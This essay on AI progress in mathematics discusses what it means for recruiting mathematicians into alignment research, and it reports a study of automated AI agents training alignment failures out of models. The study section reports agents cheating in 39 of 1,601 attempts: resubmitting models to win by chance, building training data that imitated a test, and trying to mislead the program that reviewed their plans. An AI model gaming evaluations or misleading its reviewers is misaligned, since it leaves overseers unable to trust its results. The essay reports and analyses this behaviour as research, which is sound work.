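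Today's systems vary in this respect. The Riemann proof is close to a yes-or-no answer for now, since mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but are still trying to work out why. One senior mathematician tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). The post predicted something like this, saying that models trained to produce Lean proofs might reason in increasingly inscrutable ways, although other models could probably translate the results into readable English.

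The third machine writes a good textbook on any mathematical topic, which the author thinks would be a "game changer". The author got better concepts for thinking about intelligence from Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity*, despite having done little research in the subject and invented none of the results. Writing such a book is open-ended, because the writer has to decide which ideas matter and avoid being distracted by ones that are merely interesting. The author expects that by the time an AI can do this for AI safety better than people can, we will probably already be dead.

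This prediction assumes that AI won't be able to write a really insightful textbook before it becomes dangerous. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers another possibility, that AI will solve the hardest mathematics problems while still struggling to plan a wedding. In that case, theorists might have the third machine for some years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky is much more worried. He said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If he is right, mathematicians who start learning about alignment now may have very little time to use what they learn.

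### Who will choose the definitions?

One view is that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will concentrate on choosing questions and definitions. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov takes roughly this view of mathematics. He says that AI solves problems people have posed, and that nobody yet knows whether it can pose scientific problems itself. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) also accepts that no one can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at the final verification, but expects this to change fairly soon.

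If this is right, recruiters should look more for mathematicians who invent useful concepts, because being brilliant at solving other people's problems is now much less of an advantage. Olympiad scores measure problem solving, so they may become a worse guide to who will be useful, even if they still identify very intelligent people.

The strongest evidence that machines lacked the second ability came from an August 2026 essay, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. It sorts AI's mathematical successes up to then into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others applied known techniques that experts on the problems either didn't know or hadn't thought to use. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used algebraic number theory, and a specialist in that subject who looked for a counterexample would probably have found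 one, but specialists had no particular reason to look. None of the results needed an extensive new theory. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which gives this account some support.

The essay, which appeared before the October and November results, predicts that AI will eventually create new theories, probably sooner rather than later. The Riemann proof is an obvious test of that prediction. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up, is more impressed by another recent proof from Claude, of a 1979 conjecture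 by Leslie Valiant about the limits of efficient computation. He says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose, though an original choice of tools is different from a new theory.

AI may already be choosing some of the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some problems in the October release were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

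Even a machine that was excellent at inventing mathematical definitions might be poor at defining "corrigible". In mathematics, it could try thousands of definitions and keep those that led to short proofs or solved old problems. It would have no such test of whether a definition captured what an AI's operators wanted. Yudkowsky's warning about famous people applies equally to machines that learned in fields with quick feedback.

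Human mathematicians don't have a test for this either, but they could help check what AI produces. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and famous, so experts can easily see whether a Lean file states it correctly. But a purported Lean proof that an AI is "safe" might contain hundreds of unfamiliar definitions, any of which could leave out something important. Checking them would require someone who is comfortable with formal mathematics and also understands how the real system could fail.

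One commenter on *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* suspected that AI proofs more often settle a conjecture with standard techniques, which teaches people little. Some mathematicians have said this is happening, but the commenter was wary of believing them because many seemed biased enough to play down AI's results.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI has also begun to do empirical alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models:

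- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in the data being processed
- seeking power
- deceiving people under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions, copy good behaviour from a stronger model, or use a method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

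The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model scored 40% on a test before training and 85% after, the method had closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't get a high score by fixing the behaviour on one test and neglecting the others. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%.

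The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. Their top-ranked method for each problem also improved the model's behaviour on another test that the agents didn't know about, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on larger models.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for that long cost about $130 at the rate Chen and colleagues give, excluding the computers used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

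Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The best of four human ideas would score only about 3 points too high.

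The most striking figures also compare different things. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best person must have come far closer to the agents than the average researcher did. An employer who can find that person may care more about how the agents compare with the best researcher than with the average one.

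In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from and let them improve it. Across 30 runs, these agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Since experienced people's choice of direction made no clear difference here, research taste may not stay valuable everywhere. However, all the agents had read the same human research. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature review, the agents closed about nine points less of the gap. They were very good at improving existing ideas, much as the AI systems in the August essay were good at applying known mathematics.

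The study matters most for the hiring of fast experimenters, the people employers wanted most in 2024. If a problem already has good tests, an organisation may soon need fewer people to try one training method after another. It will still need people who can build the tests and notice when an agent is cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a test or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

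The study provides much less evidence about whether to hire mathematicians. It treats the 28 researchers as one group, so it can't show whether those with mathematical training had better ideas than the others. Chen and colleagues also chose problems with public tests, which they contrast with harder ones such as eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody has a reliable way to score an answer. An agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Someone would first have to notice the failure and decide how to measure it, and neither the people nor the agents had to do that in the study.
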